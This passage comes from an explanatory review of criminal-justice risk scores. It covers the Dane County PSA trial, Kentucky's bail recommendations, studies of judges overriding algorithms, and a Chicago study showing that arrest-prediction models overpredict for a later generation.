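The rate of new arrests was 28 percent with the PSA and 27 percent without it. The trial also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. The researchers concluded that the PSA had neither helped nor harmed.

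Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses as to why. One is that the PSA's scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. This comparison may understate the PSA's accuracy, because high scorers whom the commissioner detained part of the time had fewer chances to miss a hearing, and those who got out may have been safer than their scores implied.

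The other possible reason is that bail hardly affects what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with, say, a low cash bail. In the first year's cases, the printout made roughly six more decisions in every 100 match the recommendation. If the defendants in those six cases were no more likely than others to be among the 5 percent, the PSA would have changed about three outcomes in every 1,000 cases. A trial of this size could not detect so small a change, even if the score ranked people well.

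### Comparing the judge, the judge with a score, and the score alone

The final report measures what happened to defendants, while Ben-Michael and colleagues measured how often each decision was correct, without having to guess what individual people would have done.

The researchers call a decision correct if it fits what the person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would have behaved is a false positive, and a signature bond for someone who goes on to misbehave is a false negative. Court records can show the false negatives but not the false positives, because nobody observes how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem.

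Randomising the advice avoids this problem when the comparison is between judges with and without the score. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and commissioners give signature bonds to 750 in each.

| Out of 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then arrested | 200 | 180 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 550 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

The score has removed 20 false negatives and 20 false positives. People were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should contain the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond. If that number is 700, 150 of them got needless cash bail from the judge alone and 130 from the judge with the score. If it is 650, the figures are 100 and 80. The difference is 20 either way, so the researchers don't need to know the true number.

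The argument requires that the printout affect defendants only through the choice between signature bond and cash. That may not be quite true, because commissioners also set conditions such as drug testing and monitoring, and a high score might have led to stricter ones. The same commissioners also handled cases with and without the printout, so what they learned from the printouts could have influenced their decisions in the other cases. Goldkamp and Gottfredson had randomised judges to avoid this problem. Imai and colleagues looked for such carry-over in Dane County and found no sign of it.

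Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the 1,891 first-year cases and found that showing judges the PSA did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, false positives or false negatives for any of the three outcomes.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so that comparison can only give a range. These are the 943 cases in which the commissioner did not see the PSA:

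| | PSA would give signature bond | PSA would demand cash |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner gave signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner demanded cash | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the PSA agreed in 659 cases, so they were right or wrong together. The PSA was harsher in 195 cases, and the records show which was right because these people were released on a signature bond. Which was right is unknown only for the 89 people whom the PSA would have treated more leniently.

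If 20 of the 195 had a new violent arrest, the PSA would have been right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, which is 155 more mistakes than the commissioner made. Even if none of the 89 unknown people would have had such an arrest, that would offset only 89 of those mistakes, and the PSA would still have made 66 more than the commissioner. The comparison can be inconclusive for a more common outcome. If 68 of the 195 had any new arrest, the PSA could have made anywhere from 30 fewer mistakes than the commissioner to 148 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow these ranges by combining both groups and using the recorded facts about each defendant.

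The study found that the PSA alone would produce substantially more needless cash bail than commissioners did, for all three outcomes. For violent arrests, its overall share of wrong decisions was also significantly higher than theirs. It was not clearly better or worse than the commissioners on false negatives.

The same method works for any rule that can be applied to the old cases. The researchers gave Llama 3, a language model, the facts that go into the PSA and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the commissioners and made more mistakes. They also looked for the best way to combine commissioners with the PSA. This was to show the printout only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales, which would have prevented about one wrong decision in every 100 cases.

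The journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), has the same conclusions. Both versions use interim data from about 40 percent of the trial's cases and present the findings as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final results.

### How much depends on the weight given to each error

The PSA alone did poorly partly because it would have required cash bail from 36 percent of defendants, while commissioners acting alone required it from 25 percent. A different threshold for cash bail would have changed the comparison without changing how the PSA ranks defendants.

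Whether 36 percent is too many depends on how bad a needless cash bail is. Count a false negative as a cost of 1 and a false positive as a cost of ℓ. If a person has a probability p of misbehaving, a signature bond has an expected cost of p, and cash bail has an expected cost of ℓ(1 − p). Cash bail is therefore the better choice only when

p > ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

If both errors are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. Only 5 percent of these defendants had a new violent arrest, so very few can have had a 50 percent chance of one. By that standard, a court should give nearly everyone a signature bond. A rule that requires more cash bail will therefore almost always look worse than one that requires less, however well it ranks defendants by risk.

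Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. For violent arrests, the commissioners were clearly better whenever ℓ was at least 0.35, so even someone who thinks a needless cash bail is only about a third as bad as a violent arrest should prefer them. For missed court dates, they were clearly better when ℓ was at least 1.63. Below those values, neither the commissioners nor the PSA was clearly better.

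### Why did the New York simulations look so much better?

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a risk score could cut missed court dates in New York by a quarter without jailing more people. In Dane County, missed court dates did not fall when commissioners were given a score. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the New York estimate assumes that the score determines who is released, whereas in Dane County the commissioners still decided.

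Much of the difference between the two results comes from how little the commissioners changed their decisions. The New York simulation assumed that the score made every decision. In Dane County, the printout moved commissioners' decisions only about a fifth of the way towards the PSA's recommendations. Suppose that following the score completely would have cut missed court dates there by a quarter, as in the New York simulation, from 18 percent to 13.5. A fifth of that improvement is less than one percentage point. With 1,891 people, chance alone can move the difference between the groups by about 3.5 points in either direction, and with the full trial's roughly 4,700 cases it can still move it by more than two. The trial would probably have missed an improvement that small.

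The studies also examined different decisions. The New York researchers compared release with jail, which prevents people from missing court. The choice in Dane County was between a signature bond and cash bail, and some people given cash bail pay it and are released. In Imai and colleagues' data, 23 percent of people given cash bail had a new arrest, compared with 29 percent of those given signature bonds. Better decisions about cash bail can therefore improve outcomes less than better decisions about jail.

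Neither point explains why the PSA alone did worse than the commissioners. An obvious possible cause is the threshold for recommending cash bail. The New York simulation held the number of people in jail constant, so the score could outperform judges only by ranking people better. In the Dane County comparison, the PSA recommended cash bail for far more people than the commissioners did. To separate ranking from harshness, researchers could use the same data but raise the PSA's threshold until it recommended cash bail for 25 percent of defendants. The published comparisons do not include that test. The final report found a weak link between scores and missed court dates, which suggests that the PSA's ranking was also a problem.

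The New York score was a machine-learning model, while the PSA adds up points for nine facts. Complexity may not be the important difference, because ordinary logistic regression did almost as well as machine learning in New York except with the very riskiest defendants. Both New York models were trained on New York's own recent records, whereas the PSA's points come from cases in many other places. The PSA's weak performance in Dane County could therefore be due to either poor local fit or simplicity. Telling which would require a model trained on Dane County cases, which nobody in these studies built.

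The Dane County comparisons avoid the imputed outcomes that New York's estimates partly depend on, but they give a range instead of a single figure and use a much smaller sample. The trial is the stronger evidence on what happens when a court gives judges a score, because it measured that directly. It provides little evidence on whether a well-built local score could outperform judges, because it tested neither a local score nor a court that followed one.

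### One county, two and a half years

Randomisation makes a trial's two groups comparable, but it cannot account for changes after the trial, and Dane County began to change almost as soon as its trial ended. A county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print a PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. A timeline by MDRC (2023), a research organisation, places the COVID-19 shutdown in March 2020. According to the Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice*, the county set up an independent pretrial services department in 2022 to reduce its reliance on jail and cash bail.

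Each of these changes could alter the result. If commissioners now use cash bail less, the PSA has fewer decisions to influence. If the new department helps people get to court, the scores may now predict missed court dates even less well. Commissioners who see a PSA in every case may also come to trust it more, or learn when to ignore it. They may also get worse at judging risk without it, which would make the trial's "judge alone" group a poor guide to how well they would do if the county withdrew the tool.

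Trials elsewhere could show how much of the result is specific to Dane County. The Access to Justice Lab agreed to run similar trials in Polk and Linn Counties, Iowa, each with two years of randomisation and two years of follow-up. In January 2024 it was still checking whether its two explanations held at other sites, and it promised Dane County a combined report.

To find out whether the effect lasts, a court would have to keep withholding the score in a small random share of cases, rather than just add more sites. Dane County's method would make this easy, since it needs only the last digit of a case number, but the county gave up its comparison group when it began printing a PSA for everyone.

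## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Most courts adopt a risk score without running an experiment, so researchers estimate its effect from court records. These studies can't isolate that effect as well as the Dane County experiment, because other things usually change along with the score. But they cover many more cases, and some track for years whether judges keep using the score.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

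Kentucky began scoring defendants in 1976. In March 2011 it introduced a new points table, built from its own court records, that sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk. Within 24 hours of each booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge to describe the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level. The judge then set bail within minutes.

A law that took effect that June required officers to report the risk level on these calls. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

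In the points table in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), a pending case counts for 7 points, while a missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse count for 2 each. A defendant with all four has 13 points, the top of the moderate range, so the law recommended release without money bail. A felony conviction would add one point, making the same defendant high-risk, and the judge would get no recommendation.

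Megan Stevenson studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new arrests rose as well. The changes then shrank as judges gradually returned towards their earlier habits.

An issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 percent before the law to 67 percent after it. The share would have reached 100 percent if judges had followed every recommendation.

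Judges responded to the law, but much of their response didn't affect who was released. Before the law, they had allowed release without money bail in only 32 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases, but many of the other defendants paid their bail, so 63 percent were released overall. If a judge stopped requiring bail from someone who would have paid it, that person saved money but the release rate stayed the same.

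The 2011 law also makes before-and-after comparisons difficult because one section directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. People accused of those misdemeanors no longer reached a bail call, so the remaining defendants probably faced more serious charges. Release rates could therefore have fallen, and new arrests risen, even if judges made decisions as before. To avoid this problem, Albright later excluded every charge that the citation rule covered.

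### Predictions and recommendations

Kentucky is unusual because it introduced its recommendations without changing its predictions. Most courts introduce both at once, so researchers cannot tell which influenced judges. Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the points table stayed the same.

Albright compared defendants with 13 points, who became eligible for the recommendation, with defendants with 14 points, who did not. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but judges might already have treated them differently because officers called one "moderate" and the other "high". Albright therefore measured how much the gap between their rates of release without money bail grew after the law. Suppose judges released 20 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second without money bail before the law, and 28 percent and 12 percent afterwards.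 The gap would have grown by 8 percentage points, which is 40 percent of the first group's original 20 percent rate.

Albright's actual estimate of the increase for defendants near the cut-off was also about 40 percent. Part of that increase could have come from judges who had never asked about risk levels until the law required officers to report them. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Decisions there implied that judges had already used risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent.

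A second check used people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a formula to see that these defendants were low-risk, but release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct

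where the costs are damage to the judge's reputation. Suppose half of the people given money bail stay in jail, each at a cost of 2 to the judge, and 20 percent of those released without bail misbehave, each at a cost of 6. Money bail then costs the judge 1 on average and release costs 1.2, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation lowers the blame for a bad release from 6 to 4, release costs only 0.8 and the judge chooses it. The predicted risk is 20 percent in both cases.

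The results also fit other explanations. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature, or may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. A software company's recommendation that judges can ignore without explanation might have less effect.

The legislature's choice of cut-off was also a policy decision. About 90 percent of defendants scored low or moderate, so the law recommended far more leniency than judges had been showing. To match existing practice, the state would have had to stop recommending release at 4 points instead of 14.

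### Unequal responses to the same score

Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. In an interview with The Intercept (2020), Stevenson suggested that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

An earlier version of the study, Albright (2024), traces most of the gap to differences between judges. Judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, whether the defendant was Black or white. This can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in two counties both start by releasing 30 percent of defendants without money bail.

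| | County A | County B | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Black defendants | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Released without money bail after the law | 50% | 35% | – |
| White defendants released without money bail | 45 | 17.5 | 45% |
| Black defendants released without money bail | 5 | 17.5 | 38% |

The gap rose from zero before the law to seven percentage points after it. Each judge already treats defendants equally, so retraining judges to do so would not close the gap. The state would have to get County B's judges to use the recommendation as much as County A's judges do.

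*Disparate Justice*, a later KyPolicy analysis of Kentucky's courts, reports that nearly 60 percent of cases were still subject to money bail and that the share varied by county. The Intercept found that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Kentucky also tried releasing people arrested for low-level offences automatically, without bail or a judge's decision. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright finds that the program cut their total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The program covered a different group from the 2011 law, so the two results are not directly comparable.

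### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges are mainly supposed to consider risk when they set bail, but at sentencing they also consider how much punishment someone deserves, so they may have a good reason to depart from a risk score. Virginia gives judges a score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help them find low-risk offenders who could serve a sentence outside prison.

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022). After the state adopted the tool, sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

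Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a person's score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less responsible for what they do, so they tended to be lenient with a group that the tool rated as high-risk. This leniency reflected a conflict of goals, not necessarily a mistake in prediction, which casts some doubt on studies that count every lenient decision about a risky person as an error.

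A lack of treatment programs may also limit how much judges use the tool. Garrett and Monahan considered this possibility in *Judging Risk*, which surveyed judges in Virginia. A judge who agrees that someone is low-risk still needs somewhere other than prison to send them. If that is the problem, paying for treatment places would change sentences more than improving the formula would.

### New Jersey changed everything at once

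People often cite New Jersey as the success story for pretrial risk scores. In January 2017, the state began using the PSA statewide and nearly eliminated money bail. Its courts reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018.

The PSA cannot have caused all of this. The same reform let judges hold dangerous defendants without bail after a hearing, set deadlines for bringing cases to trial, and created a statewide service to supervise people on release. The jail population also began falling in 2016, before most judges had seen a score. MDRC found in a 2019 evaluation that police had begun issuing more summonses, which kept people out of jail before any judge got involved.

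Researchers can compare New Jersey's results after the reform with what earlier trends would have predicted, but this measures the effect of the whole package. To isolate the effect of the score, they would need courts that adopted the other changes without it, and there were none because the law applied to every county. A state that adopted the score but kept money bail could not expect the same results.

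Even in New Jersey, the score does not decide every case. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes the state's instructions to judges, which recommend against release for a murder charge regardless of the scores. In the courtroom that Torres and colleagues observed, judges also often overrode recommendations.

### Are overrides improvements or mistakes?

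Courts let judges override a risk score because judges may know something that the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues give an example from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region, where judges receive a written report on each defendant. The algorithm recommended releasing the defendant with regular in-person check-ins. But the report also showed that the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering children, and a pretrial officer had noted a threat to others, signs of mental illness, and an earlier release on similar charges. A judge who overrode the recommendation because of these facts might prevent a serious crime, or might jail someone mainly for being homeless.

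The study, since published by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies*, examines whether overrides like this make decisions more accurate. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The city built its own points-based tool, which recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations for release.

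Many overrides reflect only a judge's preference for releasing more or fewer people. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants, they looked at the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks people as the algorithm does will have the same rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) as the algorithm. A higher rate means the judge has chosen less well whom to release.

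The selective labels problem arises again here, because judges jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so their behavior on release can't be observed. The researchers got around this by using the nearly random assignment of judges within each shift. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, 12 percent misbehave under judges who release 80 percent of them, and 13 percent misbehave under judges who release 90 percent. Extending the line suggests that 14 percent would misbehave if all of them were released, which gives the misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases everyone below that score.

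The result depends on extending the line correctly. Without extending the line, anywhere from none to 98 percent of the judges could be doing worse than the algorithm, depending on how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. However, many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line does not have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

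In the study's main estimate, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The table applies these averages to 1,000 defendants.

| Who decides | Released | Misconduct rate among those released | People who misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, free to override | 830 | 15.9% | 132 |
| Algorithm alone | 830 | 13.5% | 112 |
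| Random choice | 830 | 14.7% | 122 |
| Everyone released | 1,000 | 14.7% | 147 |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69 percent of judges would have had a lower misconduct rate if they had picked people at random. This is one of the study's less certain findings, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all.

The table's estimates call for caution because the 14.7 percent figure for releasing everyone has a standard error of one point. If releasing everyone leads to 147 people misbehaving and the judges' choices lead to 132, then only 15 of the 170 people in jail, or 9 percent, would have misbehaved. The judges would have been jailing people who were much safer than those they released. But if the true figure were 16.7 percent, two standard errors higher, about 21 percent of the people in jail would have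 misbehaved, and the judges would have been choosing better than chance.

Angelova and colleagues also argue that the city could release everyone and still have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. The rate would fall, but the number of people who misbehave would rise from 132 to 147 because more people would be free. Whether jailing 170 fewer people justifies 15 more cases of misconduct is a question of values.

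Different goals do not seem to explain the judges' poor results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Unlike Virginia's sentencing judges, these judges were legally required to consider only risk. Breaking that rule out of sympathy for certain people does not seem to explain the results either, because at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group the researchers tried, including groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

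### What the better judges do

The best judges used overrides well. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group that probably did worse than the algorithm and a group that was more likely to do better. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use them to decide which judges to trust. But the differences were not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

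The better judges and the other judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates for people with similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used. The researchers also built a model of each group's decisions from those facts alone, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The two models performed almost equally. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions and the other judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked.

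For example, the weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct especially well. They were more willing to release people with warning signs that pretrial officers had noted, even though those signs did predict misconduct.

The groups also set different conditions. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money bail. The better judges were about 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Angelova and colleagues treat this as evidence that the better judges understood defendants' needs. But if treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges may have succeeded by changing what people did after release rather than by predicting it more accurately.

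The researchers asked judges to rate the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to set money bail, and 28 replied. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less on race. These answers fit the court records, although the sample is small and judges may not report their own reasoning accurately.

Judges' backgrounds did little to predict which of them were in the better group. Experience, political party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and one result that strong could easily arise by chance.

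A court could restrict overrides, but a strict rule would also stop the good ones. Giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges use might be more useful, if staff can record them reliably. A more complex formula would help only a little. When the researchers applied the New York study's machine-learning method to the same facts, misconduct fell by another 0.4 percentage points.

### How judges think about the scores

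Court records show when judges depart from a score but not their reasoning. Yacoby and colleagues asked eight judges from two states to think aloud as they decided invented cases. All worked in districts that use the PSA and had served for an average of 16 years. Each judge saw the facts, the scores and a recommendation.

The researchers then gave the judges notes showing how a small change in the facts would alter the recommendation. In the shoplifting example at the start, the judge would read that without his pending charge, the defendant's risk level would fall from 4 to 3. The researchers hoped judges would use the notes to see how much a recommendation depended on a single fact, and perhaps look more closely at that fact.

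None of the judges changed a decision because of the notes. At first they thought the notes described real changes to the defendant's record. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the notes because they said their job was to judge the actual person in front of them. Further coaching made no difference. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible, because lawyers often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if the defendant's past had been different.

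Eight volunteers cannot represent all judges, but the result gives reason to doubt that judges will notice when a score has become unreliable. A lawyer or researcher can check a published formula, but a judge with five minutes for a hearing may not.

Other judges described using scores to protect themselves, which supports Albright's theory about blame. In interviews by the researcher Esthappan, described in techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), judges often deferred to the score when they thought a charge arose from poverty or addiction and posed little danger to the public. A mistake in such a case was unlikely to hurt their reputation. Some also said scores saved time.

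### When judges change and the score does not

Risk scores affect defendants mainly through judges, so a change in judges' habits can alter a score's effect as much as a change in crime or policing can. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 200 people a year whom judges would otherwise jail. Judges accept 100 of those recommendations in the first year but only 30 in the fourth, so the number of people the tool keeps out of jail falls by 70 percent. If the score's calibration and ranking accuracy stayed the same, a conventional validation study would not detect this decline.

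Judges in Kentucky and Virginia responded most strongly to risk scores at first, so a study of only the first year would have overestimated the lasting effect. Other changes may explain part of the later decline. Kentucky replaced its points table with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so judges there were not responding to the same tool throughout. In Virginia, the kinds of people whom judges sentenced may have changed.

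Judges' responses can also change within days. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The extra detentions were mainly of people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released did not noticeably decrease.

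Angelova and colleagues consider this an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that judges may instead have expected more blame for a bad release while the public was paying attention. Training judges to reason better about risk might help if they overreacted. But if they were worried about blame, they already knew that the risk was unchanged, and they would need protection from blame instead.

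The mid-Atlantic city suspended its tool in March 2020 because the tool relied on in-person interviews, which the pandemic had stopped. The PSA requires no interview, so a court that used it could have continued.

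## Old scores tested on new people, places and laws

Courts often keep a risk score for many years. Until about 2020, New York City used a score built in 2003, according to Montana and colleagues, so an 18-year-old scored in 2018 was three when it was built. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a New York score held up on newer cases, but only on cases at most five months newer than its training data. Other researchers have tested scores on people from a different generation or county, or after a new bail law or the start of a pandemic.

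### A generation apart in Chicago

In the mid-1990s, researchers drew a representative sample of Chicago children, from newborns to 18-year-olds, and began interviewing them and their families at home. Others later matched the participants to Illinois arrest records running to 2020. Montana and colleagues used data on 1,057 of these people to test whether models trained on those born from 1979 to 1988 could predict arrests among those born in the mid-1990s, who were 6 to 17 years younger.

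Each model predicted whether police would arrest a person between the ages of 17 and 24. The simpler version used six facts: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the person's main caregiver. The fuller version used 35, including neighborhood poverty and violent crime. The researchers measured nearly all of these facts at about the same ages in both groups. They tried ordinary logistic regression, two variants that guard against overfitting (lasso and ridge), and random forests. All four methods overpredicted arrests in the younger group. The table shows two of the models.

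| Measure | Six facts, logistic regression | 35 facts, lasso |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction in younger group | 89% | 56% |

The calibration slope is the slope of the best straight line, starting from zero, between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. A slope of 1 means the two match on average. With a slope of 0.53, people the model gave a 40 percent chance of arrest were arrested about 21 percent of the time (0.53 × 40), so the prediction was 89 percent too high (1 ÷ 0.53 = 1.89). With the slope of 0.64, it was 56 percent too high (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). A single slope averages over all levels of risk, so the error at any one level could be larger or smaller.

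Robert Sampson, one of the four researchers, has since restated the result for a wider audience, with different figures. His February 2026 essay for Vital City says that the models overpredicted by more than 50 percent, while Next Big Idea Club's *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility*, a summary of his book, says nearly 90 percent. The study supports both figures because the amount of overprediction depends on the model.

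### Did the ranking survive?

The AUCs suggest that it mostly did. The 35-fact model's AUC fell by only 0.018, and the six-fact model's fell by 0.057. Some of that drop might have occurred without any social change, because models tend to do better on the group whose data they were built from.

A second test gave a worse result. Montana and colleagues trained new models on the younger group and checked whether the old and new models put the same young people in the riskiest quarter. Across eight comparisons, from four methods and two sets of facts, the overlap averaged 53 percent and ranged from 44 to 64 percent. Chance alone would give 25 percent. If a city had 400 young people and 100 places in a program for the riskiest, an old model with the average overlap would give 47 of the places to people whom a new model would have left out.

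To check whether rankings vary from one model to another anyway, the researchers compared the models trained on the older group with each other. Those rankings overlapped by 65 to 98 percent, and the researchers concluded that the change of generation caused the extra disagreement. But unlike the old and new models, those models all learned from the same people. Two small samples of people would produce somewhat different rankings even in a city where nothing had changed, so the 53 percent figure probably exaggerates how much social change altered the rankings.

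### Race and earlier arrests

The overprediction appeared in every racial group that the study could examine.

| Group | People | Slope, six facts | Slope, 35 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and other | 242 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Black | 386 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Latino | 424 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The six-fact model's error was proportionally largest for the white group, whose predicted risk was more than twice the actual rate. But the error in percentage points can be larger for Black youths than for white youths. If the model predicted arrest rates of 50 percent for some Black youths and 20 percent for some white youths, slopes of 0.60 and 0.45 would put the actual rates at 30 and 9 percent. The model would then overstate risk by 20 points for the Black youths and 11 points for the white youths. This may be why Sampson can write in the Vital City essay that arrests fell most among the most disadvantaged,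 particularly poor Black youth, although the table seems to show the opposite.

Most bail scores rely on criminal records, which the main models left out. The researchers therefore added whether police had arrested the person at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, which still means overprediction of 67 and 35 percent. Results were similar when they used arrests from 17 to 21 to predict arrests over the next three years, a period closer to the one real tools use. The problem also persisted among people with very low self-control. Adding an arrest record therefore makes a score less dependent on the year a person was born, but what the record means also changes over time, since two arrests by age 18 meant something different when Chicago police were arresting far more teenagers.

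### Why lowering every prediction would not be enough

If the base rate alone had changed, a court could fix an old score by multiplying everyone's odds by the same number, using the formula given earlier. In a logistic regression, the intercept (the model's baseline) would change, but the weights on the individual facts would not. Montana and colleagues fitted the six-fact model separately to each generation and compared the two. In the table, a positive weight raises the predicted odds of arrest and a negative one lowers them.

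| Fact | Weight, born 1979–88 | Weight, born mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family on welfare | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Caregiver divorced, separated or widowed | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 |

The intercept fell sharply, so the base rate did change. But the last three weights also moved by more than chance would readily explain, and one went from clearly predicting lower risk to clearly predicting higher risk. A court that corrected only the intercept would still score the child of an immigrant too low and a child from a family on welfare too high. Which weights move depends on what other facts are in the model, so the table is poor evidence about immigrant families but better evidence that the weights as a whole changed.

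The two weights for self-control are almost equal, so it separated people about equally well within each generation, but the risk that went with a given level of self-control changed. In *Marked by Time* (2026), Sampson reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. Someone who knew only a young man's self-control could rank his risk against that of his classmates, but would need to know when he was born to estimate it as a percentage.

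The study could not identify exactly what had changed. Adding census measures of the participants' neighborhoods at ages 9, 13 and 17 did not reduce the error. Leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference either, although Sampson's essay reports that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90 percent between 1995 and 2020. An earlier analysis of the same people found that changes in behavior and changes in policing contributed about equally to the gap in arrests, which suggests that the old models mispredicted policing as well as young people's behavior.

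### From a city's children to its defendants

These results come from a cross-section of the population, most of whom had few or no arrests. A bail score is only for people who have just been arrested, and it predicts their behavior over the next few months. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people with arrests or convictions.

*Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), an earlier paper on the same 1,057 people, gives some idea of how the result might differ. It sorted the people by how often police arrested them at each age.

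| Group | Expected arrests a year at peak | Share of older generation | Share of younger generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 74% | 88% |
| Medium | 0.35 | 21% | 9% |
| High | 1.44 | 5% | 4% |

The medium group shrank by more than half, while the high group changed much less. People who are arrested often account for a disproportionate share of any court's cases. Multiplying each group's share by its peak arrest rate suggests that the high group accounted for about 44 percent of arrests at that age in the older generation and 53 percent in the younger. A young defendant would then be somewhat more likely to belong to the high group, even though young people in general were arrested less often. A score trained on defendants from the older generation might therefore overpredict by less than the Chicago models did.

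However, Neil and colleagues attribute nearly a third of the gap between generations to lower arrest rates within the groups, almost all of it among people in the high group. Judges see these people most, and old scores would overpredict their arrests. Without a study of defendants, nobody can say whether this effect is larger than the opposing one.

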